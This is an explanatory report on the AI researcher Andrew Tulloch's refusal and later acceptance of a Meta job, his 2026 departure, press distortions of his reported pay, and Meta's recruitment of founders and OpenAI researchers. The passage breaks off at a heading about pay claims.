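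Meta also had a professional appeal for an engineer of training systems, because Zuckerberg could offer him larger clusters than a startup with $2 billion could build. If Tulloch's mission was to train the largest possible models, Meta was the better place for it. Mission explains his refusal only if he cared more about what Thinking Machines Lab was trying to make, which it described as AI systems that people could understand and adapt to their own needs. He has published nothing that shows whether he did.

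Jin and Hagey stress loyalty to Murati, and Moore repeats the idea in *What would it take for you to work for Mark Zuckerberg?*, a comment piece for the Independent. But Tulloch's history with her was fairly short. They overlapped at OpenAI for less than a year before she left, and he had worked for Zuckerberg for far longer. Many of the researchers who followed her came from the post-training team, which taught models how to communicate with people, while Tulloch worked on pretraining.

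Loyalty to his co-founders and the staff is a more believable explanation than a deep attachment to Murati. Investors were putting $2 billion into a company whose main asset was its people, and a founder who left for Meta that same month would have damaged the funding and embarrassed everyone he had helped to recruit. By October the company had the money. Babu dates the release of its first product, Tinker, a service for adapting language models, to the same month, and Tulloch may have wanted to stay until the launch. He seems to have done something similar a year later. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reported that he put off leaving Meta until it had launched a new family of models. Two departures are weak evidence of a pattern, but this explanation accounts for the timing better than attachment to Murati does.

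Siegler found the refusal especially damaging to Meta because pay had apparently kept Tulloch at Facebook in 2016, so an offer of $1 billion ought to have worked. Brockman's emails weaken that comparison, because they show that Tulloch worried about the pay cut but not why he finally stayed. He was also in a different position nine years later, after years of senior engineer's pay and with a share in a company worth billions. Moore argues that people like this have already made more than they can easily spend, so a larger offer means "adding another zero that you don't really need". Tulloch's wealth is not known, but it is reasonable to assume that he could afford to say no, which makes the refusal easier to understand but doesn't explain why he preferred the startup.

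He may also have refused because he expected to make more money, either from his shares or from a higher offer from Meta. Matt Deitke, a young AI researcher, rejected Meta's first offer that summer and accepted a larger one, and in 2016 Brockman had expected Tulloch to negotiate. But no source reports that Tulloch asked Zuckerberg for more, and his October terms are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether waiting improved them.

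Tulloch's colleagues also refused, which suggests that they had reasons in common. They all owned shares in a promising new company that was about to complete a record funding round. That would explain why the whole group stayed, whereas Tulloch's savings or his feelings about a former employer could explain only his own refusal. It would also explain why the refusals did not last once the next funding round ran into trouble and colleagues began to leave. This is probably the best account of July 2025, but it is an inference about a group, and Tulloch may have had unrelated private reasons.

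### How a conditional maximum became a plain sum

Other outlets dropped the conditions within days. Gulf News put "$1.5b job offer" in its headline and opened with "a staggering $1.5 billion compensation package over six years". It mentioned stock performance only when reporting Stone's denial. That condition was in the Journal's original report, but a Gulf News reader would naturally take it for Meta's excuse.

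TheFly, a financial news service, wrote of a "$1.5B+ package over six years". Jin and Hagey had written "as much as" about the money and "at least" about the years, so TheFly's version turned the maximum amount into a minimum and dropped the possibility that the payout would take longer than six years. A hurried writer may have put the plus sign on the money instead of the years.

Currency added to the confusion, because Tulloch is Australian and the Australian press followed the story closely. Startup Daily's *YEAH BUT NAH* converted the basic package of US$1 billion into A$1.54 billion, and the maximum of US$1.5 billion into A$2.31 billion. Its headline refers to him turning down a "$1.5 billion offer", which is correct for the basic package in Australian dollars. To a reader who doesn't notice the currency, the headline appears to match the American ones, but those refer to US$1.5 billion,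 which is half as much again.

The most garbled version appeared in The Nightly, an Australian newspaper. Evensen's *Aussie tech ‘genius’ Andrew Tulloch reportedly rejects billion-dollar deal* described the $1.5 billion as an offer to buy Thinking Machines Lab and said the offer "included" top bonuses and extraordinary stock performance. No buyer can include a rise in its own share price in an offer. The Journal had reported the bonuses and stock performance as conditions on the money, but the article presented them as extra benefits.

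More careful writers also led with the $1.5 billion figure, mainly because the largest number makes the best opening. Moore begins by asking how many people would turn down $1.5 billion, and explains several paragraphs later that the sum was not guaranteed and depended heavily on Meta's stock. The article by 凤凰网科技 gives both conditions correctly in its text, but its headline and the caption under Tulloch's photograph give the figure without them, and most people who came across the story probably saw only a headline.

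When Tulloch did join Meta in October 2025, he was already associated with the $1.5 billion figure. NewsNation's *Meta hires AI researcher after earlier $1.5B offer was rejected, disputed* handled this well by writing "up to $1.5 billion", including Meta's denial, and explaining that the terms he had accepted were not public and might not resemble the earlier offer. Others, including The Next Web the following April, assumed that he had accepted the original package. In September 2026 Albergotti introduced him as someone known for being one of the highest-paid employees in the technology industry, which he may well have been, although that reputation came from an offer he had turned down.

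## Tulloch's move to Meta in October 2025 and departure in September 2026

Tulloch told his colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab on Friday, October 10, 2025, that he was leaving, and the Wall Street Journal reported the next day that he was going to Meta. In a statement to the Journal, quoted by Reuters, a spokesperson for the startup said, "Andrew has decided to pursue a different path for personal reasons." In a longer excerpt printed by The American Bazaar, the spokesperson called Tulloch's work "foundational", said the company was grateful for what he had helped build, and promised to finish what they had started together.

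The statement did not mention Meta, and Meta did not answer Reuters' request for comment, so at first only the Journal reported where Tulloch was going. He later confirmed the move by listing TBD Lab on his personal website.

Thinking Machines Lab had released its first product, Tinker, just days before. Tinker lets customers fine-tune openly available language models, which means training them a little further on the customer's own examples to do a particular job better. The customer writes the training program, and Thinking Machines Lab runs it on its own GPUs and handles scheduling and failures. Tulloch specialised in keeping training runs going on large numbers of GPUs, so the spokesperson probably meant it when calling his work foundational.

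### What Meta paid him

The main evidence on Tulloch's pay is a report by the news site Axios. Its unnamed source said that the package he accepted was smaller than both the offer he had refused and the reported $1.5 billion. The source may have been close to Meta and keen to show that it had not overpaid. Still, this is the only report that compares the two packages, and nobody has contradicted it.

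The comparison sets only an upper limit. If the refused offer was worth about $1 billion, as Jin and Hagey's sources said, Tulloch could have accepted $900 million or $100 million. If Meta's spokesman was right to call this description ridiculous, the limit is lower. The source also treated the refused offer and the $1.5 billion as different amounts. That fits the Journal's original story, in which $1.5 billion was the most that a smaller package could have paid.

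A lower offer in October would make sense. In early summer Zuckerberg had a new division to fill and was bidding against a startup that was about to close a record funding round. By October, according to The American Bazaar, he had hired more than 50 specialists from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Apple, Anthropic and xAI. Meta had paused hiring for its AI division in August, and it cut jobs there later in October. Tulloch was still a valuable recruit, but Meta needed him less. He may also have had less bargaining power if he had already decided to leave the startup, since no source mentions another company bidding for him then.

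However, Axios's source compared only the size of the packages, and Tulloch may have been right to think the smaller second one better. If Meta had offered him $700 million over four years, for example, he would have earned less in total than with $1 billion over six, but $175 million a year instead of $167 million. The second package could also have contained more guaranteed pay. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says Meta's offers to researchers that year included large cash bonuses and compensation for shares they gave up by leaving another employer. A candidate might well prefer $500 million on those terms to a larger sum that depended on Meta's share price.

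### How the refused offer came to be reported as his pay

Many articles say that Tulloch joined Meta for $1.5 billion. In October 2025 the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist wrote that he "reportedly received" a package that could be worth that much over six years, and attributed this to The Wall Street Journal. But in August, Jin and Hagey had reported in the Journal that he "said no" to the offer.

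The error probably came from summaries of the October news that left out his refusal. Shah's article accurately states that the earlier offer depended on bonuses and stock performance, but it does not say that Tulloch turned it down. The American Bazaar also leaves out the refusal, and it changes the condition about Meta's share price into "exceptional stock incentives", as if they were part of the package. Anyone who read only these articles would naturally connect Zuckerberg's offer of up to $1.5 billion with Tulloch's move to Meta. The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch* could lead to the same mistake because it gives the figure straight after the news of his move, although it mentions that Meta had called the number ridiculous.

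The claim that Tulloch joined Meta on a $1.5 billion package resurfaced when he left in September 2026. Calcalist's *Meta loses its $1.5 billion AI recruit* opens by saying that Meta hired him with a package reportedly worth as much as $1.5 billion, but then says that he "initially turned down the offer" and joined several months later. It does not say whether he joined on the same terms. It also dates the Journal's report of the offer to October 2025, which would put his return to Meta in 2026. Ynet's *Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI shaken by billion-dollar pay, exits and fears* also says he joined on the $1.5 billion package. Ynet and Calcalist belong to the same publishing group, so their agreement adds little support for the claim.

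Other outlets were more careful. Gizmodo's *Andrew Tulloch, Poster Child for Out-of-Control AI Spending, Reportedly Quits Meta* recounts the offer, includes Meta's denial and says that nobody knows what he was ultimately paid. TNW's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving* says that nobody has disclosed the sum he accepted, which corrects the assumption TNW had made in April.

### Why he changed his mind

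Tulloch does not appear to have publicly explained why he took a job in October that he had refused in the summer. In its statement, the startup cited only "personal reasons", which can refer to anything from a family illness to a quarrel with the chief executive. The phrase may have been literally true, in which case the reason is private and the other explanations matter less than they seem to.

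A good explanation of why Tulloch joined Meta in October has to include something that had changed since July. Meta was already rich in July and had far more computing power than Thinking Machines Lab, and Zuckerberg was already asking him to join, so several of the usual explanations don't account for the delay.

Tulloch's obligations to the startup were different by October. The company had the investors' money and customers could use Tinker, so his departure would do less harm than in July. This explains why he felt free to go, but not why he wanted to. His departure still did damage, since Thinking Machines Lab was in early talks about its next funding round by November.

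Tulloch, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI, may have wanted different work. Thinking Machines Lab planned to train its own models, but its first product helped customers adapt models that other companies had trained. Meta expected to spend up to $72 billion in 2025, mostly on data centers and their equipment. That is 36 times what Thinking Machines Lab had raised in July, and the startup also had to pay its staff out of that money. Meta already had more computing power in the summer, but by October Tulloch had several more months' experience of what a startup could do without it. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) lists technical resources, culture and mission among the things that distinguish the companies competing for top researchers. No source close to Tulloch has said that this was his reason.

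Meta's new division had also become easier to judge. It was mostly a plan when Zuckerberg first approached Tulloch, and Wired's sources at Thinking Machines Lab doubted whether Wang was the right person to lead it. By October, dozens of experienced researchers had joined, including people Tulloch knew from OpenAI, whom he could ask about working for Wang. If he had thought the plan too risky in July, he could reasonably have changed his mind after seeing who had joined.

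Tulloch may instead have left because he had become less happy at the startup. Some senior people there disagreed with Murati about whether to sell the company, and several colleagues left in January 2026, three months after he did. He could have seen the same problems earlier. But no report links him to those disagreements, and investors were discussing a valuation of roughly $50 billion within weeks of his departure, so the company's prospects must still have looked good to outsiders.

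Money is the hardest motive to assess. Axios's source makes it unlikely that Tulloch had been holding out for an offer with a higher total. The date also counts against a purely financial explanation. He left about nine months after co-founding the company, and on a common schedule a quarter of his shares would have vested three months later. If he held 5% of the company, that quarter was worth $150 million on paper at the July valuation. Someone who cared mainly about money would have waited, unless the shares vested on better terms or Meta compensated him for the loss. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* shows that Meta was willing to compensate recruits for such losses, so the date does not rule out money as his main motive.

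Tulloch most likely left Thinking Machines because he wanted to work on larger models than the startup could train soon, and the completed funding round and the launch of Tinker probably made it easier to leave. This explanation fits his career and the dates, but it depends on guesses about his preferences, and a private reason could have led to the same events.

### His work in TBD Lab

Tulloch joined Wang's TBD Lab, which The American Bazaar describes as one of four teams in Meta Superintelligence Labs and as working near Zuckerberg's office. 凤凰网科技, summarising the Journal, reported that people had seen his arrival as a major victory for Meta and the end of the previous summer's frantic hiring.

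Very little is public about what Tulloch did at Meta. His website described the job as "working on superintelligence", which could apply to anyone in the division. Neither Meta nor the press has reported his title, the size of any team he led, or any system he built. He probably worked on training infrastructure, since he had done little else in AI for a decade.

Meta released the AI model Muse Spark in April 2026, a year after the disappointing release of Llama 4 and six months after Tulloch arrived. Six months is long enough for him to have made a real difference to the training of a large model. In a 54-day training period like the one Meta's engineers described for Llama 3, cutting the time for each step by a tenth would save more than five days. But teams also spend months before a run choosing the data and model design and testing them on smaller versions. If TBD Lab followed the usual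 order, other people had made some of those decisions before he arrived.

On September 8, 2026, Meta launched an agent, also called Muse. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with software instead of only answering questions. With a user's permission, Muse can send emails, shop on websites and do other jobs on that person's behalf. Gizmodo adds that it can write code and operate a computer, and that Meta was marketing it to ordinary users rather than developers.

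Albergotti describes the launch as a "new family of open source AI models and AI assistant", while 凤凰网科技, TNW and Gizmodo mention only the agent. Meta had used the Muse name for its models since April, so Albergotti may have been describing the whole product line. Either way, the product depended on models TBD Lab had been building, and so, at least indirectly, on Tulloch's group.

### The departure

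Tulloch told his colleagues on Wednesday, September 9, the day after the launch, that he was leaving. Albergotti reported the news in Semafor that afternoon, citing one person briefed on the matter. He wrote that Tulloch had been delaying his departure until Meta had successfully launched Muse. If so, Tulloch decided to leave before September, less than eleven months into the job. Albergotti does not say how long Tulloch had waited.

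In its first story, published the same day, the Journal reported that Tulloch had not told his colleagues where he was going. He did not respond to the Journal's questions, and Meta declined to comment. On Thursday, according to TNW, the Journal's Erin Woo and Meghan Bobrowsky cited people familiar with the situation in reporting that he was joining Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Neither company had confirmed the move when TNW published its article, and Tulloch's website still listed him at TBD Lab.

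InternetUA's *Зірковий дослідник ШІ залишає Meta та переходить до Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian news report published the next day, says that Tulloch will work on performance and inference at Anthropic. Inference means running a finished model to answer users' requests. Performance engineers look for ways to make training and inference use fewer chips or less time. An improvement of a few percent can be worth a great deal to a company with millions of users, because it applies to every request. InternetUA took its report from another Ukrainian site, itechua, and does not name an original source for the role. The role fits Tulloch's skills very well, which makes the report more believable, but a writer who knew his career could also have guessed it. The move itself is better supported, because two named reporters at the Journal had more than one source for it.

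No outlet has reported why Tulloch left Meta. TNW wrote that his departure raised the question of how long money alone could hold a laboratory together. It is unclear whether money failed in his case, because what Meta paid him and what Anthropic offered are both secret. TNW had reported in August that Anthropic paid the highest salaries in the industry, so it may be paying Tulloch even more than Meta did.

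Some coverage also connected Tulloch's exit with a resignation at Anthropic that week. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, quit in protest on the day of the Muse launch and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Gizmodo mentioned the two resignations together, and Ynet named both men's employers in a headline about exits and fears of losing control. Nothing suggests that Tulloch left Meta over such fears, and if the Journal is right, he went to Anthropic.

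His departure also doesn't reveal much about Meta in particular, since other AI companies were losing senior researchers too. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, had left with three senior colleagues in August to found a startup, and OpenAI had lost well-known researchers that month. A few weeks earlier, Axios wrote that companies found it almost as hard to keep elite researchers as to hire them, even with enormous pay, prestigious titles and vast computing resources. Moving had also become fairly easy for someone like Tulloch, because a handful of companies wanted his skills and California law allowed him to go straight to a competitor.

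### The cost of leaving after eleven months

He may have given up a great deal of stock by leaving so early. The amount depends on his vesting schedule, which is not public. To show the range, the table gives the share of a stock grant that an employee would own after eleven and twelve months under some common schedules, assuming the stock vests in equal installments.

| Vesting schedule | Earned after 11 months | Earned after 12 months |
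|---|---|---|
| Six years, vesting every month | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Six years, vesting every quarter | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Six years, nothing until the first anniversary | 0% | 16.7% |
| Four years, vesting every month | 22.9% | 25% |
| Four years, nothing until the first anniversary | 0% | 25% |

If Meta had given him $300 million in stock vesting monthly over six years, and its share price had not changed, he would have earned about $46 million and forfeited $254 million. If nothing vested until the first anniversary, he would have earned nothing from the stock, but staying another month or so would have earned him $50 million.

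Albergotti's source said that Tulloch had postponed his departure for a product launch, so he evidently had some choice about the date. It would be strange to wait for Muse and then leave a month before receiving tens of millions of dollars. The most likely explanation is that his stock vested more than once a year, so he lost little by leaving before the anniversary. Anthropic may also have agreed to compensate him, as Meta had done for some of its own recruits, or he may have cared less about the money than most people would. Ynet reports that the scientist who left Anthropic that week, evidently Coxon, also left before his stock vested.

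If Meta paid Tulloch a large signing bonus, he may have received much of his total pay soon after he arrived. Many employers require people who leave within a year to repay part of a signing bonus, but Tulloch was so sought-after that he could have negotiated that condition away.

These examples also show that calling him Meta's $1.5 billion recruit is misleading. Even if he had accepted the original offer and the whole $1 billion had been ordinary stock vesting monthly, he would have left with about $153 million at an unchanged share price. If Axios's source was right, his actual package was smaller, so he probably left with less.

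### Meta's models in late 2026

By the time Tulloch left, Meta had recovered from the failure of Llama 4 but had not caught up with the leaders. According to a summary by 凤凰网科技, the Journal reported in September that Meta had released competitive models and a very cheap coding agent in recent months. On October 12, about five weeks after his departure, Meta introduced its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and claimed state-of-the-art results on agent tasks.

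Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, gave Muse Wonder 44 points on its Intelligence Index, which combines the results of many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, scored 65. The 44 points are for the ordinary version of Muse Wonder, and Muse Wonder Full may have come closer. Meta did better on price. *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), also by Artificial Analysis, reported that Muse Ember, a smaller Meta model, cost about a fiftieth as much per task as Muse Wonder and scored only 8 points lower.

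The published figures are not enough to tell whether Tulloch's work contributed to the low prices. Engineers like him make models cheaper to train and run, but a model can also be cheap because it is small or because its owner sells it at a loss to attract customers, which Meta can afford to do.

The same problem applies to the quality of the models. Between the spring of 2025 and the release of Muse Spark, Zuckerberg changed the leadership of Meta's AI work, hired dozens of researchers, and spent tens of billions of dollars on data centers. Tulloch arrived after most of those recruits and left before Muse Wonder came out, although he may have worked on it. To isolate his contribution, an outsider would need to know what TBD Lab's training runs cost before and after he worked on them, and which improvements were his. Meta has published neither. Even Meta's managers would find it difficult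 to identify his improvements, because when an engineer prevents a failure, there is no record of how much time it would have wasted.

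## The founders Meta hired from Scale AI and Safe Superintelligence

By the time Tulloch joined Meta, Zuckerberg had hired founders from two other AI companies. Alexandr Wang joined as part of Meta's purchase of almost half of Scale AI. Daniel Gross joined after Zuckerberg failed to buy Safe Superintelligence, so his case is closer to Tulloch's.

### Zuckerberg's approach to Wang

Wang was in a staff meeting at Scale AI in April 2025 when Zuckerberg asked him on WhatsApp whether he had time for a call. Llama 4 had just disappointed developers, and Zuckerberg was looking for advice. They talked for about 44 minutes, and two days later Wang sent a long memo about what he would do in Zuckerberg's place. His first principle was that Meta didn't need many people, as long as they were exceptionally good, and his second was to be willing to start from scratch. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman,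 2026) retells the story as the two men told it on a podcast in October 2026.

Zuckerberg was ready to rebuild the team and wanted someone who could persuade top researchers to leave their labs. If he and Wang remember the memo correctly, the recruiting campaign that reached Tulloch a few months later followed Wang's advice. They told this story the week Meta released Muse Wonder, when both had good reason to make their partnership look wise. Fortune had already reported in June 2025 that they began spending more time together that April, which supports their account of when the partnership began.

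### The terms of the Scale AI deal

Meta completed the deal in mid-June. *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale. *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (Axios, 2025) rounds the price to $15 billion, in cash, and puts Scale's valuation at more than $29 billion. The two reports are consistent, since paying $14.3 billion for 49% implies a valuation of about $29.2 billion.

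Meta owns nearly half of Scale by value, but its shares carry no votes, so it cannot vote on directors or a sale. Capital Brief reported that Wang kept his seat on Scale's board, which still gives Meta some influence. *Meta Befriends Scale AI* adds that Meta received priority access to Scale's data operations.

Scale's investors and employees shared the payout in proportion to their holdings, according to TBPN Digest's *Meta to pay ~$15B for 49% stake in Scale AI* (2025), and the company had $900 million in cash afterwards. UNB reports that Wang assured employees with equity that they would benefit. If Scale had paid out the whole $14.3 billion, someone who owned 1% would have received $143 million and kept a stake of about half a percent.

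A job offer pays only the person who leaves. When Tulloch went to Meta, his colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab lost a co-founder and, as far as anyone has reported, received nothing. Scale's shareholders also lost their chief executive, but they received a lot of cash for shares that had been hard to sell.

The $14.3 billion that headlines describe as the price of hiring Wang also bought Meta a stake in Scale. The deal valued Scale at slightly more than double the $13.8 billion at which investors had valued it in 2024. Scale's revenue was expected to grow just as fast, from $870 million in 2024 to $2 billion or more in 2025. The 2024 valuation was about 16 times that year's revenue, and the valuation in Meta's deal was at most 15 times the revenue expected for 2025. By this rough measure, Meta paid no obvious premium for Wang. However, the 2025 forecast depended on customers who might not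 want to share a supplier with Meta.

The Decoder's *Meta invests $14B in Scale AI, acquires 49% stake* (2025) says that several other Scale employees were expected to follow Wang to Meta. Most of the staff stayed with Scale, and Jason Droege, its chief strategy officer, became interim chief executive. Droege, the founder of Uber Eats, had joined Scale less than a year earlier.

### Why Meta bought less than half

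According to The Decoder, CNBC reported that Meta chose this structure to avoid the regulatory risk of a full acquisition. In the United States, a company generally has to notify the competition authorities before a large purchase of voting shares and then wait, usually for 30 days. Buying non-voting shares does not trigger this requirement. The authorities can still investigate the deal, but they cannot delay it just by reviewing a filing slowly.

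In June 2025, Meta had particular reason to be wary of buying another company outright. The Federal Trade Commission had sued to undo its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and the judge had not yet ruled on whether Meta had gained a monopoly through acquisitions.

The structure also suited Zuckerberg, who needed Wang and some of his colleagues quickly but had little use for the rest of Scale's large data-labelling business except as a supplier. If Scale stayed independent, it could try to keep selling to Meta's competitors, and Meta would own half of whatever it earned.

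*Meta Befriends Scale AI* compares the deal to three from 2024, in which Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired leaders from the startups Inflection AI, Adept AI and Character.AI. In those cases the larger company mainly paid for a licence to the startup's technology. Meta instead bought shares, at a much higher price, but as in the earlier deals, the founder left and the company carried on without him.

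### What happened to Scale's customers and staff

Scale's customers included Google and OpenAI. A company that orders training data has to tell the supplier what it wants its models to learn, and sometimes provides examples of their failures. That information would be useful to competitors such as Meta, which became Scale's largest shareholder in June 2025 and whose AI chief sat on Scale's board.

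Particle.news' *Meta Finalizes $14.8 Billion Scale AI Investment, Wang to Head Superintelligence Effort* reports that Google and Microsoft were moving away from Scale because they were concerned about sharing proprietary data. Particle.news summarises other outlets' stories and doesn't give the amount of business the two companies withdrew. Their concern was reasonable, and they could use other suppliers.

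In July, Scale cut about 200 employees, roughly 14% of its staff, and stopped working with about 500 contractors. Droege told employees that the company had expanded its generative AI business too quickly. That may well be true, but Scale had also just lost orders from large customers, which would leave it with too many people, so the deal could have contributed. Employees with shares had the payout to help them through the loss of their jobs, but contractors normally own no shares.

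### The bid for Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI, where he was chief scientist. His co-founders were Gross, who became chief executive, and Daniel Levy, another former OpenAI researcher. Although the company sold nothing, by the spring of 2025 investors valued it at $32 billion, more than Scale.

Entrepreneur's *Meta Poaches the CEO of a $32 Billion AI Startup*, citing CNBC's sources, says that Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence earlier in 2025. Sutskever rejected both that offer and Meta's attempt to hire him. Meta then began talking to Gross and his venture capital partner, Nat Friedman.

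The Verge described the bid more cautiously, reporting in June that Meta's talks with Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Perplexity had all ended before a formal offer, for reasons that included price and strategy. It did not say which reason applied to which company. Price would have been a problem with Safe Superintelligence, whose existing valuation was more than twice what Meta had just paid for its share of Scale. But Sutskever's refusal to join Meta himself suggests that a higher bid would not have changed his mind.

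### Gross, Friedman and their venture fund

Meta hired Friedman from an investment fund rather than an AI laboratory. He and Gross ran the fund, called NFDG after their initials, which had stakes in leading AI startups. Friedman had earlier been chief executive of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

Huang and Weinberg's *Meta in Talks to Hire AI Investors Friedman and Gross* reported that Meta was also discussing a partial buyout of the fund, which was worth billions of dollars on paper. Calcalist's *I expect miracles* later reported that Meta had gained a stake in it.

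The buyout removed an obstacle to hiring Friedman and Gross. Venture investors usually earn most of their money years after they invest, when the fund sells its holdings at a profit, so taking a full-time job elsewhere can cost them a great deal. Buying part of the fund could give them some of that profit early, much as an employer compensates a new engineer for the unvested stock they gave up by leaving their old job. Meta also acquired an indirect stake in startups that might compete with it. It is unclear how much of the money went to Friedman and Gross and how much to the fund's outside investors.

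Gross left Safe Superintelligence on June 29, 2025. Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs a day later, but Calcalist's *Zuckerberg declares Meta’s superintelligence era but one key figure is missing* noted that Gross stayed out of public view. Sutskever confirmed the departure that Thursday, and sources told Reuters that Gross would lead Meta's AI products division. Publicly, Gross parted on good terms, writing that Safe Superintelligence's future was "very bright" and that he expected "miracles to follow".

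### How Sutskever protected his staff

Sutskever became chief executive and made Levy president. In a message to staff and investors that he later posted publicly, he acknowledged rumours that other companies wanted to buy Safe Superintelligence and said it would stay independent, as Calcalist and The Decoder reported. He added that it had the computing power and team it needed. The company had recently raised $2 billion, so it could afford to refuse a sale.

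The message probably helped keep employees from leaving. Employees who expect a sale have reason to look for other jobs, and those whose chief executive has just left for Meta might suspect that he knew something they didn't. By becoming chief executive himself, Sutskever showed that the person they had joined to work with was staying.

Safe Superintelligence had also discouraged its employees from naming the company on their LinkedIn profiles, so that rivals could not easily recruit them. This works better against ordinary recruiters, who often search LinkedIn by employer, than against Zuckerberg, who could ask researchers which of their former colleagues were good. It became less effective when Gross went to Meta, because he presumably knew everyone at the startup by name. Whether he helped Meta approach any of them is not public.

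Murati was less able to hide who worked for her, because she had announced her founding team in February and many of its members were well known from their time at OpenAI.

### Comparison with Thinking Machines Lab

| | Scale AI | Safe Superintelligence | Thinking Machines Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person Zuckerberg or Meta first approached | Wang, in April 2025 | Sutskever, in the first half of 2025 | Murati, by June 20, 2025 |
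| Response | Scale sold a 49% stake | Sutskever refused to sell or to join Meta | Murati refused to sell |
| Founder who joined Meta | Wang | Gross | Tulloch, after first refusing |
| Date of that founder's departure | June 2025 | June 29, 2025 | October 2025 |
| Additional purchase by Meta | Nearly half of the company | A stake in Gross and Friedman's fund | None reported |

At Scale, Zuckerberg wanted to hire the same person who could agree to a deal, so one negotiation settled both. Sutskever and Murati each refused a deal, and Meta then hired a co-founder from each of their companies. Refusing kept the companies independent but could not keep their co-founders from leaving, because California employers have few ways to stop people from joining a competitor.

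Gross left within days of the first reports of Meta's failed bid. Tulloch first turned Meta down, and left at least 16 weeks after Zuckerberg approached Murati. No source suggests that Gross also refused at first. Their different jobs may be one reason. Gross was an executive and investor at a company organised around Sutskever's research, and Meta was offering him a much larger business to help run. Tulloch built training systems, and in July his colleagues still needed him to get a first product working.

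Their shares may also have mattered. Safe Superintelligence was just over a year old when Gross left. If he was on the common schedule, in which nothing vests for the first year and a quarter vests at the end of it, he would have just received a quarter of his stake. If that stake was 5%, the quarter was worth $400 million on paper at a $32 billion valuation. Tulloch left Thinking Machines Lab before his first anniversary, so on the same schedule none of his shares would have vested. Neither man's terms are public, so this is only a possible explanation.

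Meta had wanted Sutskever, one of the most influential researchers in the field, but ended up with his business partner. Tulloch had been Zuckerberg's main target among the staff at Thinking Machines Lab, and Meta eventually hired him.

### Wang, Friedman and Gross in late 2026

In August 2025 Meta split its new division into four groups for research, training, products and infrastructure. According to Fortune (2025), all four leaders reported to Wang, including Friedman, who led product and applied research. It is unclear whether Friedman still held that post in late 2026.

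Gross moved from products to computing power. In January 2026 Meta created a unit to plan and build its data centers, with a target of tens of gigawatts, and put Gross in charge of capacity strategy, according to TBPN Digest. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute* (Stanciuc, 2026) still listed him that July as a leader of the unit, called Meta Compute, alongside Meta's head of infrastructure, Santosh Janardhan, and its president, Dina Powell McCormick. Bloomberg had just reported that the unit was working on a way to sell spare capacity to other companies. The work suits Gross, a former investor, but is very different from the research Meta had wanted from Sutskever.

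Wang was still Meta's chief AI officer in late November 2026, despite the early doubts about him at Thinking Machines Lab. Witman reports that Meta expected to spend $130 billion to $145 billion on data centers and other capital projects that year, about twice as much as in 2025. Wang recalled that Susan Li, the chief financial officer, repeatedly took him aside at a meeting in Hawaii in late 2025 to warn him that "this model has to work".

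On November 22, 2026, seventeen months after Zuckerberg hired him to build superintelligence, he published a warning of his own. He wrote that people would probably be unable to control AI that improved itself without limits, and that they should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. He also criticised colleagues in the industry who treated superintelligence as inevitable. Giella (2026) reported the warning the next day in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*.

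## The researchers Meta hired from OpenAI

Wang, Friedman and Gross came to Meta to lead. To build the models, Zuckerberg wanted researchers who had recently built them elsewhere, and he looked mainly at OpenAI. Jin and Hagey reported that by August 1, 2025, Meta had contacted more than 100 OpenAI employees and hired at least 10. Both numbers are minimums, and some of the 100 may have received a message but no offer, so one in ten is only a rough estimate of Meta's success rate. At that rate, if each person decided independently, a recruiter who approached a dozen people would hire nobody about 28% of the time. Zuckerberg contacted slightly more than a dozen people at Thinking Machines Lab, so their unanimous refusal is less remarkable than it seemed at the time.

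### The recruits and their work

Zuckerberg named eleven new researchers and engineers in his memo of June 30, 2025, which Fortune (2025) published in full. Seven came from OpenAI:

| Recruit | Work at OpenAI, as Zuckerberg described it |
|---|---|
| Trapit Bansal | Reinforcement learning for reasoning; the o-series models |
| Shuchao Bi | GPT-4o's voice mode and o4-mini; led multimodal post-training |
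| Huiwen Chang | GPT-4o's image generation |
| Ji Lin | o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and others |
| Hongyu Ren | GPT-4o, o1-mini, o3 and others; led a post-training group |
| Jiahui Yu | o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o; led the perception team |
| Shengjia Zhao | ChatGPT, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 and o3; led work on synthetic data |

Multimodal models handle images and sound as well as text, and synthetic data is training material generated by other models. Zuckerberg's description of most of these people as "co-creators" of the models is generous. *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist* (Wagner, 2025) notes that OpenAI credited more than 20 "foundational researchers", including Zhao, on o1, its first reasoning model.

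All seven except Chang had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Engineers train such a model by having it attempt many problems, then adjusting its weights to make the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. According to Fortune, Meta had not yet released a reasoning model, so Zuckerberg was hiring to fill a specific gap. Someone who has trained one knows which approaches failed, and that knowledge can save a new team months of experiments. Several of the recruits had also worked on the same models as Tulloch.

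Meta also hired Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who had helped set up OpenAI's Zurich office after leaving Google DeepMind. In mid-July Wired reported that Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, who had worked on reasoning at OpenAI and before that at Google, were joining too.

That makes twelve names. Wagner wrote on July 26 that "more than a dozen" former OpenAI employees had joined in two months, so Meta had probably hired a few people whose moves got little attention. A month later, Field gave the number as "as many as 10" in *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*. Field seems to have turned the Journal's minimum into a maximum; TheFly had done the reverse with Tulloch's $1.5 billion.

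### The $100 million and $300 million claims

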